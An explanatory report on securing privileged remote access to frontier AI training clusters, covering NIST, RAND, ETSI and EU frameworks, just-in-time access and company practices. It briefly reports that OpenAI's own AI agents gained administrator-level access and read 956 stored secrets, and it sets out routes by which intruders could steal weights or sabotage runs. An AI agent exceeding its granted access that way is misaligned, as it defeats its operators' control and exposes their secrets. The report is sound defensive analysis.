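# Restricting Privileged Remote Access to Frontier AI Training Clusters

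## Who reaches into a training cluster from outside, and by what routes

A training cluster is a large group of computers used together to train an AI model. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best models of its time, the cluster may contain tens of thousands of accelerators (the specialized chips that do the arithmetic), and a single training run can last weeks or months. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

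People operate these clusters largely from a distance. Researchers start jobs from an office or from home, administrators repair servers remotely, and suppliers' engineers log in to diagnose their own equipment. Some of them hold privileged access, which is the ability, beyond that of ordinary users, to change a system, its users or its protections, or to read its most sensitive data. Companies grant this access because the machines often need quick repairs. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, report that hardware in data centers of this density fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that the failure of one node (a single server in the cluster) can cascade and halt a run of several weeks. The same access would let a thief or a saboteur do a great deal of damage, so the debate is over how much of it to give up for safety.

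### The four zones of a cluster

Guo and Tomlinson wrote their analysis for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued it as draft SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026. They divide an AI data center into four zones, a plan they borrow from high-performance computing, the field of scientific supercomputers.

Nodes in the computing zone prepare training data, train models and serve finished ones. Fast links connect the accelerators within each rack and the racks to each other. During a training run, the accelerators hold the weights in memory and update them at every step.

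The data storage zone holds the training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model that let a run resume after a fault. Training requires frequent checkpoints, so the zone contains versions of the model that could be stolen long before the model is finished.

Outside connections arrive in the access zone, where the cluster authenticates users and administrators and controls what they may do. The zone offers command-line sessions, web portals and data transfer. It has more functions in an AI data center than in a scientific one, since it also receives customers' requests to finished models through an AI gateway and has dedicated transfer nodes that move datasets in and out at high speed. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that these extra functions expose the zone to greater threats. They add that some high-security centers can limit how fast data passes through the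 gateways in either direction.

Administrators use the management zone to configure the nodes, provision storage and networks, manage identities and watch for trouble. The zone also contains the job scheduler, which decides which work runs on which machines, and much of the logging and anomaly detection. A person with full control of the management zone can therefore change the other three zones and may also be able to tamper with the record of those changes. A separate network connects this zone to each server's baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the server even when its operating system is off.

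The draft covers only this computing environment. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the systems that manage power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel, all of which NIST assigns to a related initiative. This is a large gap for remote access, because vetting contractors and vendors' engineers falls under personnel and supply chain. The draft discusses insiders as a threat and recommends that a human give final approval to critical actions, but its worked example is releasing a model into production. It does not specify how administrators should log in, how long a credential should last or how many people should hold one.

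Guo and Tomlinson's text is also still a draft. In August, NIST's page for it listed only the July version, and no revision appears to have followed since comments closed on 25 September 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final text may be incorporated into federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications were. The firm also observes that the draft's security measures burden data center operators more than the tenants and model owners who share the responsibility.

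### Who connects, and what each of them needs

In the draft, "administrator" covers people with very different jobs and employers. The table sorts the remote users of a typical cluster by the work they do. Companies divide this work differently, and in a small company the same person may appear in several rows.

| Who connects | Usual work | Access the work calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Start and watch training jobs, change training code, read results | A user account, permission to submit jobs, and the data for their own projects |
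| Cluster administrators | Configure nodes, storage and networks; repair faults | Full control of particular machines, and tools in the management zone |
| Security staff | Read logs, investigate alerts, stop intrusions | Sight of logs from every zone, and power to suspend accounts or isolate machines |
| Cloud or colocation operators | Run the servers, or the building and its networks, for the AI company that rents them | Control of hardware, and in a cloud also of the software layer beneath the tenant's operating system |
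| Vendor engineers | Diagnose accelerators, switches and storage | Short-term access to the faulty equipment, its firmware and its diagnostic data |
| Contractors | Any of the jobs above, on another firm's payroll | The same access as the employees who do that job |
| AI agents | Write code, run experiments, look for faults | Whatever the task needs, under an identity separate from the person who launched them |

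Very few of these jobs require anyone to copy a model's weights. A researcher needs to run a model and measure it, and an administrator who replaces a failed accelerator needs to know that the job has restarted. But many administrative tasks require root, the Linux account with full control of a machine, and anyone with root access to repair a server can also read what is on it. Much of the technical design in this field is an attempt to separate powers that ordinary operating systems bundle together.

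The last row is recent. Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents among a data center's insiders. These programs pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's new design principles treat every agent as an accountable identity in its own right, because agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials that make it impossible to tell who did what.

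### The basic terms of access control

Authentication establishes who is connecting, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. Either can fail without the other. An attacker with a stolen password defeats authentication, while an account with too many permissions is an authorization failure even when its rightful owner is using it.

Multi-factor authentication requires two or more kinds of proof, commonly something the user knows (a password) and something the user has (a phone or a hardware key). A user can be tricked into typing a code from a text message into a false login page, but a hardware key that follows the FIDO standard works only with the genuine site, so the false page obtains nothing it can use. Both methods check the user at login and provide little evidence of who is using the session an hour later.

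Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its present task needs. In most organizations it conflicts with standing access, which a person holds even when not using it. An administrator with standing root on ten thousand servers may use it on only three of them in a week, but anyone who steals the account can use it on all of them.

Zero trust is a reaction against an older design in which the firewall did most of the checking and anyone who got past it could move freely. Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust designers assume breaches will happen and require continuous authentication and authorization for every user, device, application and workflow, wherever on the network a request comes from. The label alone is weak evidence of a company's practice, because the maturity model published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)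 has four stages, from "Traditional" to "Optimal", and an organization at the lowest stage can still say it is on the scale.

### One administrator's session, step by step

Suppose an administrator at home gets an alert that a compute node has dropped out of a training run. The NIST draft does not describe a login step by step, and arrangements differ, but a reasonably careful company would have her log in through roughly the following steps.

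1. **The laptop.** She unlocks a company laptop. Management software confirms that the machine belongs to the company, runs current software and has an encrypted disk. An intruder who already controls the laptop can skip the work of stealing her password and simply wait for her to log in.

2. **The login.** She gives a password and touches a hardware key. An identity service checks both, looks up her role and issues a token or certificate, a digital pass that other systems will accept for some hours. A thief who copies the pass can act as her until it expires, and can do so from another computer unless the company has tied the pass to her laptop.

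3. **The bastion host.** The pass admits her to a bastion host, a hardened machine in the access zone through which all administrative connections must pass. It verifies the pass, confirms that she is on the list of administrators and records the session. A thief in her session can go wherever she is allowed to go. A thief who takes over the bastion host itself is in a better position still, able to watch or hijack the session of everyone who comes through.

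4. **The management zone.** From the bastion host she opens the scheduler and the configuration tools, which check her role again. She sees that the node has stopped responding and takes it out of service. With her permissions at this point a thief could create new accounts, push altered software to every node, weaken the logging or send commands to the baseboard management controllers. One stolen session can become a lasting foothold here, and the foothold survives after her pass expires.

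5. **The compute node.** She connects to the node under her own name, then raises her privileges to root to inspect a driver. The node checks that her account may do so. Root lets a thief read the files and much of the memory on that machine, including any part of the weights that is there, open whatever shared storage the node can reach, and alter the training program as it runs.

The checks at the first three steps establish who she is, and the later ones establish what her role permits. None of them compares what she does with the fault she came to fix, so a thief with a live session and a plausible role passes them all. To make that comparison, a company has to add either a second person who approves the work or monitoring that flags actions unrelated to the fault, such as opening a checkpoint directory during a driver repair.

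TS 104 033, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). If the rule bars only direct logins as root, the administrator above already complies, because she signs in under her own name first. If it bars any remote use of root, most repair work in a large cluster would need someone on site.

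### Three kinds of harm

An intruder or a dishonest insider can do three different things with access to a cluster, and each takes different privileges.

To steal a model's weights, an attacker needs permission to read them and a way to move them out of the cluster. The permission may be root on a node, read access to the stored checkpoints, or the power to grant oneself either. Moving the weights out is harder because those of frontier models run to terabytes, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) argues that this size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. The attempt is worthwhile because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a stolen copy for a thousand tokens, roughly 750 words. Those figures are two years old, but the large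 gap between training and running costs is inherent to the technology.

Stealing research methods requires far less access. An ordinary researcher's account is often enough to see a valuable insight, such as a way of arranging the training data or a change to the model's architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study of this problem, points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey such an insight. RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights and judges insights harder to protect than weights, because they are spread across documents, devices and people's heads. Its main proposed defense is compartmentalization, which limits how many people and places hold a complete insight. Removing an administrator's root access does little to prevent this theft if two hundred researchers can read the same code repository.

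Sabotage requires write access to the training data, the training code, the scheduler, or a node's configuration or firmware, but it doesn't require taking any data out. A saboteur can stop the run, which the company will notice, or degrade it, which is harder to detect. Guo and Tomlinson describe poisoned data that skews training, and attacks on accelerator memory that substantially reduce a model's accuracy. They also describe silent data corruption, an accidental fault in which a defective chip returns wrong results without any error message. In a cluster with such faults, engineers could easily mistake sabotage for bad hardware.

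A control that works against one of these harms may be useless against the others. A limit on outgoing data makes it harder to steal terabytes of data but does nothing about a poisoned dataset. Read-only accounts prevent a good deal of sabotage but still allow both kinds of theft. People who disagree about how tightly to restrict remote access are sometimes worried about different harms, so it helps to ask which harm a proposal is meant to stop.

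### RAND's scale, and the argument it started

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the starting point for much of the present debate, lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights. RAND, an American research organization, compiled the list from the public record and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Eleven of the vectors involve compromising credentials or undermining or bypassing the access-control system. Others do not involve logins at all. Seven are forms of unauthorized physical access, including military takeover, and five concern people, such as bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job. Even strict restrictions on remote access therefore block only some of the 38 vectors.

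The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each vector, on a scale of one to five, against an average technology company with only common defenses. They rated eight vectors as probably infeasible for amateurs, professional criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states. RAND based its five security levels on these estimates. For each level, RAND lists the attackers a system should withstand and the measures the experts thought were the minimum needed to withstand them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

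| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of what it asks on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Least privilege, multi-factor authentication, an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, in a few monitored systems; hardware keys for sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people authorized to reach the weights, approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying difficult |
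| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except where the model is in production use |

Two of RAND's recommendations bear directly on remote access. The first, at SL2, is to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security. A company cannot restrict access to copies it has lost track of. The second, at SL3, is to reduce the number of people with authorized access, which leaves fewer insiders who could misuse their access and fewer accounts for outsiders to steal. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the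 biggest risks to a system at that level.

The experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's suggested solution is to let many people use the weights through narrow software interfaces that return results and resist copying, so that a researcher can run an experiment on a model without being able to download it. That would ease the problem for researchers but help less with administrators, who maintain the machines that run the interfaces.

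The experts also argued heatedly over limiting the rate of output from systems that hold weights. Some thought these limits were an extremely useful safeguard that would barely disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The experts disagreed even more widely about the highest security levels, with some claiming that SL3 would suffice against any attacker and others that nothing would seriously hinder a determined major state. RAND's position in 2024 was that SL5 was not yet achievable, and a later draft standard is an attempt to specify what it would require.

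These levels reflect expert judgment. Nobody has measured how often a system built to SL3 withstands the attackers it is meant to stop, and RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The study covers only the theft of weights, not the protection of research methods or the integrity of training runs, and it predates the wide use of AI agents inside clusters. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, was written with such agents in mind. It calls AI "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order requires. It also starts from least privilege, but it restricts the AI system's access.

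RAND found that its experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged at each security level than on which measures matter most. The four views examined next differ on the second question. The first is to keep remote access broad and apply basic protections thoroughly, on the grounds that most intruders exploit the lack of them. The second is to abolish most standing access, so that people request privileged access for a stated task and hold it for a limited time, with their use of it recorded. A third, stricter view is to disconnect the part of the cluster that holds the weights from outside networks, so that there are no remote sessions for intruders to steal. The fourth is to accept that some sessions will be compromised and limit how much data any session can transfer out.

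## The case for broad access with basic protections

People who favor broad access to training clusters want them to work like the supercomputers that thousands of scientists already share and reach from their own laptops. They would let researchers log in from anywhere and start and inspect their own jobs. They would spend the security budget on strong logins, prompt patching and a well-guarded management zone. No frontier developer now defends unrestricted access to model weights. Some companies publish the weights of finished models, but this does not open the clusters where they are training the next ones. People still disagree about how far beyond the basic protections a company should go.

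### How a shared supercomputer works

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California, serves researchers supported by the US Department of Energy (DOE). NERSC's *By the Numbers 2024* counts about 11,600 users from roughly 850 institutions, working on 1,179 projects. Graduate students made up 32% of users and undergraduates 10%. Some of the work is AI research. According to the DOE Office of Science's *National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC)*, the team of David Baker, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has used 1.5 million GPU hours there since 2021, partly on AI tools that predict protein structures.

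*Navigating NERSC* (Gupta, 2024) tells new users they need an internet connection, a computer with a terminal, a username, a password and a method of multi-factor authentication. They connect by secure shell (SSH), an encrypted protocol that opens a command line on a remote machine. According to NERSC's *Establishing Connections*, a user types one command, enters a password and a one-time code, and reaches one of several login nodes, which are servers in the access zone where people edit code, run small tests and submit larger jobs.

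A user who connects many times a day can avoid repeating the login. NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* describes a service that issues temporary SSH keys, which last 24 hours by default. Automated workflows sometimes need longer-lasting keys, and NERSC reviews each request for one.

To use a thousand accelerators, a user on the login node must give the job scheduler a script that specifies how many nodes she needs and for how long. When enough nodes are free, the scheduler starts her program on them under her own identity, so she doesn't need administrator rights to use that much hardware.

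File permissions keep users out of each other's work. Each file has an owner and a group, with settings for who may read, change or run it, and the operating system on each node enforces those settings. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* that these permissions and the operating system's controls are often the only barrier between users. They add that root access on one compute node may give root access to every system in the center, depending on how administrators have configured the center. A single software flaw that gives an ordinary user root access could therefore expose everyone's data.

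Large datasets travel through separate data-transfer nodes. ESnet's *Science DMZ* (2025), from the Department of Energy's research network, recommends a dedicated machine that runs only transfer software, because it moves data much better than a general-purpose one. NERSC's *Data Transfer Nodes* lists two 100-gigabit internet links on each of the center's transfer nodes. At full speed, one such link would carry a terabyte in about 80 seconds. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computing facility automatically gives every enabled user access to its transfer nodes, according to OLCF's *Data Transfer Nodes (DTNs)*. This is very convenient for an astronomer with a new sky survey, but in a cluster that held a frontier model, the same arrangement would let a thief with a stolen account and read permission copy the model out very quickly.

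Some centers place stricter limits on how users connect. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, keeps a public login server open but blocks outside SSH connections to most of its other systems. To reach its compute nodes, users must go through a jump host (another name for a bastion host), even from inside the building. The SSH gateway described in the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *SSH Gateway Connection* does not permit file transfers or tunneling (passing other traffic through the connection). Users who need either must join a virtual private network, an encrypted link into the laboratory's network.

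### What NIST changed for supercomputers

Federal security rules assume a system closer to an office network than a supercomputer, so supercomputing centers have long had to adapt them. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234), released in final form on 4 May 2026, provides a common set of adaptations. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who include staff from the Argonne, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories, tailor 60 of the standard controls to supercomputers.

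The public draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) contained 288 controls in all and left the other 228 as they were, among them AC-17, the general control on remote access, and MA-4, on remote maintenance. Several of the draft's changes show how its authors divided access between users and administrators:

- **AC-17(4), privileged remote access.** Administrators should reach the management zone by a defined and approved path, such as a bastion host, and this path should not overlap with the one ordinary users take. The draft suggests separate networks.
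- **IA-2(1), multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts.** Everyone should pass a multi-factor check on entering the system. After that, a center may let people move between nodes under the same identity without another check, but changing identity should require one. On a natural reading, an administrator who switches from her own account to root would have to authenticate again.
- **IA-11, re-authentication.** A repeated login can interrupt debugging or a long transfer, so centers often set the interval between logins to infinity. The draft accepts this for users, with safeguards such as a screen lock. It keeps normal re-authentication for administrators in the management zone.
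- **AU-2, event logging.** Thousands of nodes working in parallel can record the same event thousands of times and slow the machine down. Centers may therefore log fewer events where the risk is tolerable. The management zone gets the most detailed logging and the access zone comes next, with the storage and computing zones behind them.

These changes make work easier for users while administrators remain closely monitored, which is roughly what advocates of broad access want. They suit a frontier training cluster less well, because the weights are in the storage and computing zones, where logging has the lowest priority. A thief who used an ordinary researcher's account to read checkpoints might leave little record in the logs.

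Monitoring outgoing data has a similar weakness. Under AC-4, which covers information flow, Guo and colleagues suggest that a center inspect a copy of a large data stream while the original passes unimpeded. Inspectors can then raise an alarm about a theft, but some or all of the data may already have left.

Installing patches promptly is also harder than the label "basic" suggests. Under SI-2, the control on fixing flaws, the draft notes that long-running jobs may outlast the period in which an organization normally installs patches. A training run of several weeks is one such job. An unpatched flaw is serious on a cluster where root access to one machine may give an attacker root access to all of them.

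NIST built the overlay on its moderate baseline, the set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious harm. NIST has a separate high baseline for systems whose compromise would do severe or catastrophic harm. A company that regards its weights as a top target for foreign intelligence services should treat the overlay as a starting point, and Guo and colleagues expect some operators to add to it.

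### Live jobs, safety research and workarounds

Advocates of broad access first argue that researchers need it for their daily work. A training run can start to go wrong within minutes, and a researcher who cannot look at it may waste days of expensive computing. The draft overlay notes that ending a session can kill an interactive job and make the user lose her place in the queue, and that a user who seems idle may only be waiting for another node to finish.

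Much of this problem has a technical answer. Tools such as tmux and GNU Screen, which the draft recommends, keep a program running after the connection closes and let the user return to it later. A company can then end idle sessions without stopping anyone's work. Researchers also don't need root access to inspect jobs they started.

File permissions protect less on a frontier training cluster than on a shared supercomputer, where they keep many small jobs from separate groups apart. During a frontier run, one job may fill the whole cluster while a large team works on it. Anyone who can attach a debugger to that job can probably read the weights in its memory, and permissions set by project don't restrict people within the same project. A company can still give the whole team live charts and error logs and reserve the debugger for a few people. This slows some repairs, since those few will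 sometimes be asleep when the run fails.

Safety research is a stronger reason for broad access. In interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, researchers read the intermediate numbers that the model computes and often alter them to see how its answers change. They can't do this through an interface that returns only finished text. Other safety researchers retrain a model to find out whether it can do something dangerous. If only a dozen people may work with the weights, these projects have to wait until one of them is free, so a rule meant to make AI safer delays safety work.

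Most of these researchers could work through the narrow interfaces that RAND proposed, though. A company could store the weights under a service's account and let researchers send experiments to that service. File permissions alone would not be enough, because a user who can read a file can also copy it. Using the service will sometimes frustrate researchers, because a new method may need an operation that an engineer must first add. They can do some of the early work on smaller models that matter less if stolen. The argument from safety research therefore supports letting many people use the weights, but only weakly supports letting them all read the files.

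Another common complaint is that strict rules encourage workarounds. People with a deadline who find the approved route too slow may share an account, set up an unapproved tunnel or keep a checkpoint somewhere convenient. The company is then left with both the burden of the rule and an unmonitored copy of its weights.

This is a good reason to make the approved route easy to use, and supercomputing centers have done so without allowing unrestricted access. NERSC's 24-hour keys spare users repeated logins. MIT CSAIL can grant exceptions for automated processes after a security review. Such exceptions need monitoring because a long-lived key for an automated job provides standing access that can easily outlast the project it was issued for.

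### Whether any protection would keep out a determined state

The most ambitious argument for stopping at basic protections is that further measures would fail against the most feared attacker. RAND describes that attacker as roughly equivalent to 1,000 specialists, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. They can draw on infrastructure and access that their state has built over decades. A company that uses its weights every day has to load them onto machines that people maintain, with parts from many suppliers. Such an attacker could recruit a technician, tamper with equipment before delivery or exploit a flaw that nobody else knows about.

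Some skeptics think that no set of measures, short of never creating the model, would give a company even an 80% chance of holding out for two years against an effort on that scale. They also doubt that companies would adopt RAND's measures. In their experience, an organization that learns what the security it asked for would require tends to buy something weaker and call it equivalent. They see an early sign of this in RAND's own SL5, which calls for a completely isolated network and then for strict limits on that network's external connections. If they are right, a company that imposes severe restrictions slows its own researchers and may still lose the weights.

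The skeptics may well be right about the most capable attackers, and some of RAND's experts shared their view. Measures beyond the basics may still be useful, because one that fails against a billion-dollar operation may stop criminal groups, dishonest employees and the same intelligence services' routine operations, all of which have far less to spend.

Making theft harder also helps against states. Even a very capable state can run only a handful of top-priority operations at a time, so if it needs one of them to steal a model, it has to leave another target alone. Delay helps too, because weights lose some of their value when a better model appears. A thief who needs eighteen months therefore gains less than one who needs two weeks. A longer operation also gives defenders more chances to notice it.

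The skeptics' argument is more useful for judging individual measures. Separate administrative paths, hardware keys and fewer copies of the weights add little work for researchers and stop many attackers. A rule that delays every experiment by a day needs a much better justification, and stopping a major state is a poor one if that state could bribe someone instead.

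## The case for access granted on request, for a limited time and on the record

An administrator with standing access keeps her most powerful permissions all the time but uses them only occasionally. People who favor just-in-time access would keep the cluster connected to outside networks but take away the permissions that nobody is using. An administrator would begin the day with about as much power as an ordinary user. When a machine broke, she would request the permissions to fix it, a colleague would approve them, and they would lapse a few hours later.

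Supercomputing centers closely guard the route administrators use to connect, but this doesn't limit how long each administrator keeps privileged access. Disconnecting the cluster altogether would be far more drastic, and OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) points out that weights must be online for anyone to use them. It also treats credentials to research infrastructure as a possible target for attackers. A company that keeps its weights online can still reduce the number of credentials that give access to them at any given moment.

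### One repair, from request to review

At a company with no standing access, the administrator whose compute node dropped out of a training run would have to request temporary access to it. Companies rarely publish their procedures in full, so the details here are illustrative.

1. She logs in from her company laptop with a password and a hardware key. The identity service checks who she is, and also whether the laptop is registered to her, encrypted and up to date. So far she can read status pages and very little else.

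2. She files a request that names one node, root access, two hours and the reason, with the number of the alert that woke her. A vaguer request, such as "cluster maintenance", would give an approver nothing to check.

3. The granting service compares the request with a written policy. The policy might allow the hardware team to request root on a compute node for up to four hours, on condition that the scheduler has first taken the node out of service and cut its connection to the checkpoint storage. Root on an empty machine is much less useful to a thief.

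4. A colleague reviews the request. He confirms that the node really is down and approves with his own hardware key, on his own laptop. This is two-party authorization, and the service must reject any attempt by the requester to approve her own request.

5. The service issues a credential that works for that node, that account and those two hours.

6. She connects through the bastion host, which records the session and blocks file transfers.

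7. When the two hours are up, the credential expires and the bastion host closes the connection. If the repair is taking longer, she has to ask again.

8. Someone outside her team later compares the recording with the request. Diagnosing a driver fits the alert. Listing the contents of a checkpoint directory does not, and she would have to explain it.

Under standing access, she logged in without anyone checking her work against the fault. The reason stated in her request lets the approver check this before the session and the reviewer check it afterwards.

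Running every request through all eight steps would be tedious, so companies usually vary the policy with the risk. The service might automatically approve restarting a failed node but require two approvers for any request that touches stored weights.

### Credentials that expire

Most administrative sessions use SSH, which commonly identifies people by pairs of keys. The user keeps a private key on her laptop, and each server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts. When she connects, her laptop signs some data with the private key, and the server checks the signature against its list. An ordinary SSH key has no expiry date, so it works until somebody removes the matching public key from every server. On ten thousand machines, somebody will probably miss a few.

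An SSH certificate makes these lists unnecessary. The company runs a certificate authority, which is a service with its own signing key, and sets up every server to accept certificates signed with that key. Each certificate contains the user's public key, an identifier for the logs, the accounts she may log in to, and the times when it becomes valid and expires. It can also limit her to connecting from one network address or running a single command, or prevent her from tunneling other traffic through the connection.

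| | Permanent SSH key | Two-hour SSH certificate |
|---|---|---|
| How long a thief can open new sessions with a stolen copy | Until someone notices and removes the key everywhere | Two hours at most |
| What each server stores | A list of accepted public keys | The certificate authority's public key |
| What happens when an employee leaves | Someone must delete her key from every server | Her last certificate expires by itself |
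| What a thief would most like to steal | Any administrator's private key | The authority's signing key |

A standard SSH server checks a certificate's validity dates only when a connection opens. A session that begins in the last minute of a two-hour certificate can therefore stay open all weekend unless something else ends it, so the bastion host has to close the connection in step 7.

A copied certificate is useless without the matching private key, so a company should keep that key where nobody can copy it. Recent versions of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, can tie the key to a FIDO hardware device, which must be plugged in and touched before each new connection. Malware on an administrator's laptop then cannot copy the key, but it can still use a connection she has already opened, or trick her into touching the device to approve a connection the malware started.

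### Permissions for people and for programs

Many AI companies run their clusters with Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across many machines. In its role-based access control, a role is a list of permitted actions, such as reading the output of jobs in one project, and a binding gives that role to a person, a group or a program. Kubernetes blocks any action that no role allows, so an administrator can give an engineer only the access needed to diagnose one problem.

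Limiting access this way is harder than it sounds. Kubernetes bindings have no expiry date, so the granting service must delete each one on time. Some permissions also give the holder others. A person who may start containers in a project can usually start one that reads the project's stored passwords and, without a further restriction, may also be able to start one with root-level power over the machine it runs on. Companies close this gap with admission controllers, which check each new container against rules before it starts.

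Programs also need credentials, for example to read a training dataset or send monitoring alerts. If engineers leave these credentials in code or configuration files, anyone who can read the files can use them. A secret store keeps them encrypted, releases them only to programs and people with the right role, and records each release. Some stores can also create a new credential for each job and cancel it when the job ends.

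A secrets store offers limited protection once an intruder controls a machine that is allowed to read from it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents gained administrator-level access inside the company's systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If every secret in such a collection expired within hours, most would be useless by the next day. An intruder can still steal lasting credentials if a company makes its administrators request each session but gives its automated jobs permanent credentials.

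### Emergencies

A training run may stall when no approver is awake, or the service that grants access may itself fail. Companies therefore keep a break-glass route, an emergency way to bypass normal approval. Using it raises an alarm and leads to a review.

Companies commonly keep a few emergency accounts whose hardware keys are stored in a safe. These accounts have to work without the normal identity service, or an outage of that service will disable them too. Any use alerts the security staff at once, so they can telephone the person and ask why the account is being used. Afterwards the company replaces the credentials and reviews the session as it would an incident. It should also rehearse the procedure, to make sure before an outage that staff can open the safe.

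An attacker could create an emergency by knocking out the service that grants access, then use the emergency route. One defense is to give the emergency accounts control over machines and networks but not over the storage that holds the weights. An outage may well require someone to restart the scheduler immediately, but it is unlikely to require anyone to copy a model within the hour. The separation is imperfect, because someone with root on enough machines may find a way into the storage.

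The company should also count how often its staff use the route. If they use it every week, normal approval is too slow, and anyone who claims to be in a hurry has standing access again.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* described the company's model-training clusters. They ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Kubernetes. Microsoft's identity service checked for unusual logins. OpenAI built its own service, AccessManager, to manage permissions. It sent each request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from more than one person. Permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless the holder renewed them.

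AccessManager also addressed a common cause of excessive permissions. Employees who don't know which role they need tend to request a broad one that is sure to work. OpenAI had its GPT-4 language model suggest narrower roles that would give access to the resource the employee had searched for. The employee could reject a bad suggestion when making the request, and for sensitive roles the approvers could too.

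That account is out of date. OpenAI's identity team protects weights "across multiple cloud environments", according to an undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, so the company has evidently moved beyond a single provider. It made larger changes after the July 2026 breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and isolated risky workloads more strictly, and that it is improving its collection and monitoring of security logs. In a separate statement that August, OpenAI listed stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models.

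Two years after OpenAI described expiring permissions, its research environment still had standing privileges that the company thought worth removing. OpenAI does not say how many there were or whether they belonged to people or programs. A service that grants temporary access can work as designed and still cover only part of a cluster. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has come at great cost and delayed its research, though this applies to the whole program, not just access rules.

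Anthropic adopted a similar rule when it released Claude Opus 4. Under the system described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key and give a justification. A second person must authorize access at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who has compromised one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic describes two-party authorization as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations.

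Other measures on the list protect the laptop a session starts from. Anthropic uses binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs. It says this and its detection software together block less sophisticated malware. It also requires hardware keys and enforces session timeouts. A limit on outgoing data, still preliminary in 2025, backs up the access rules. Cloud partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, including access logs and approval of access for deployments.

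Exceptions are the weak point in both accounts. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes vital for research and that it adds compensating controls when it allows them. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Neither company says how many exceptions exist, how long a typical grant lasts or how often approvers refuse requests. Both have hired outside testers, but their accounts omit the results. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights, so it does not cover the people who use the approval system.

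### What the EU code asks

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets AI companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies have a good reason to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The Commission's enforcement was to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

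The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains several provisions on access to unreleased weights. Signatories should:

- explicitly authorize only the people and software that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the authorizations at least every six months;
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights through interfaces that have not been hardened against copying;
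- have a security team, or an automated review, examine any software interface that can reach the weights;
- keep a secure register of every device and location where weights are stored, and raise an alert if anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage;
- carry out background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change the weights, or who might reasonably obtain that access.

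The background checks cover anyone with access to the systems that manage access to the weights, including the people who run a granting service, even if they never open a checkpoint.

None of these provisions requires a second approver or a permission that expires automatically. If sixty administrators all needed access, a company could grant it to them permanently, review the list twice a year and satisfy the provision on authorization. The provision on limiting how many people have access would give the company some reason to reduce that number, but it sets no maximum. Signatories may also replace a listed measure with another if they explain to the EU's AI Office how it achieves the same objective.

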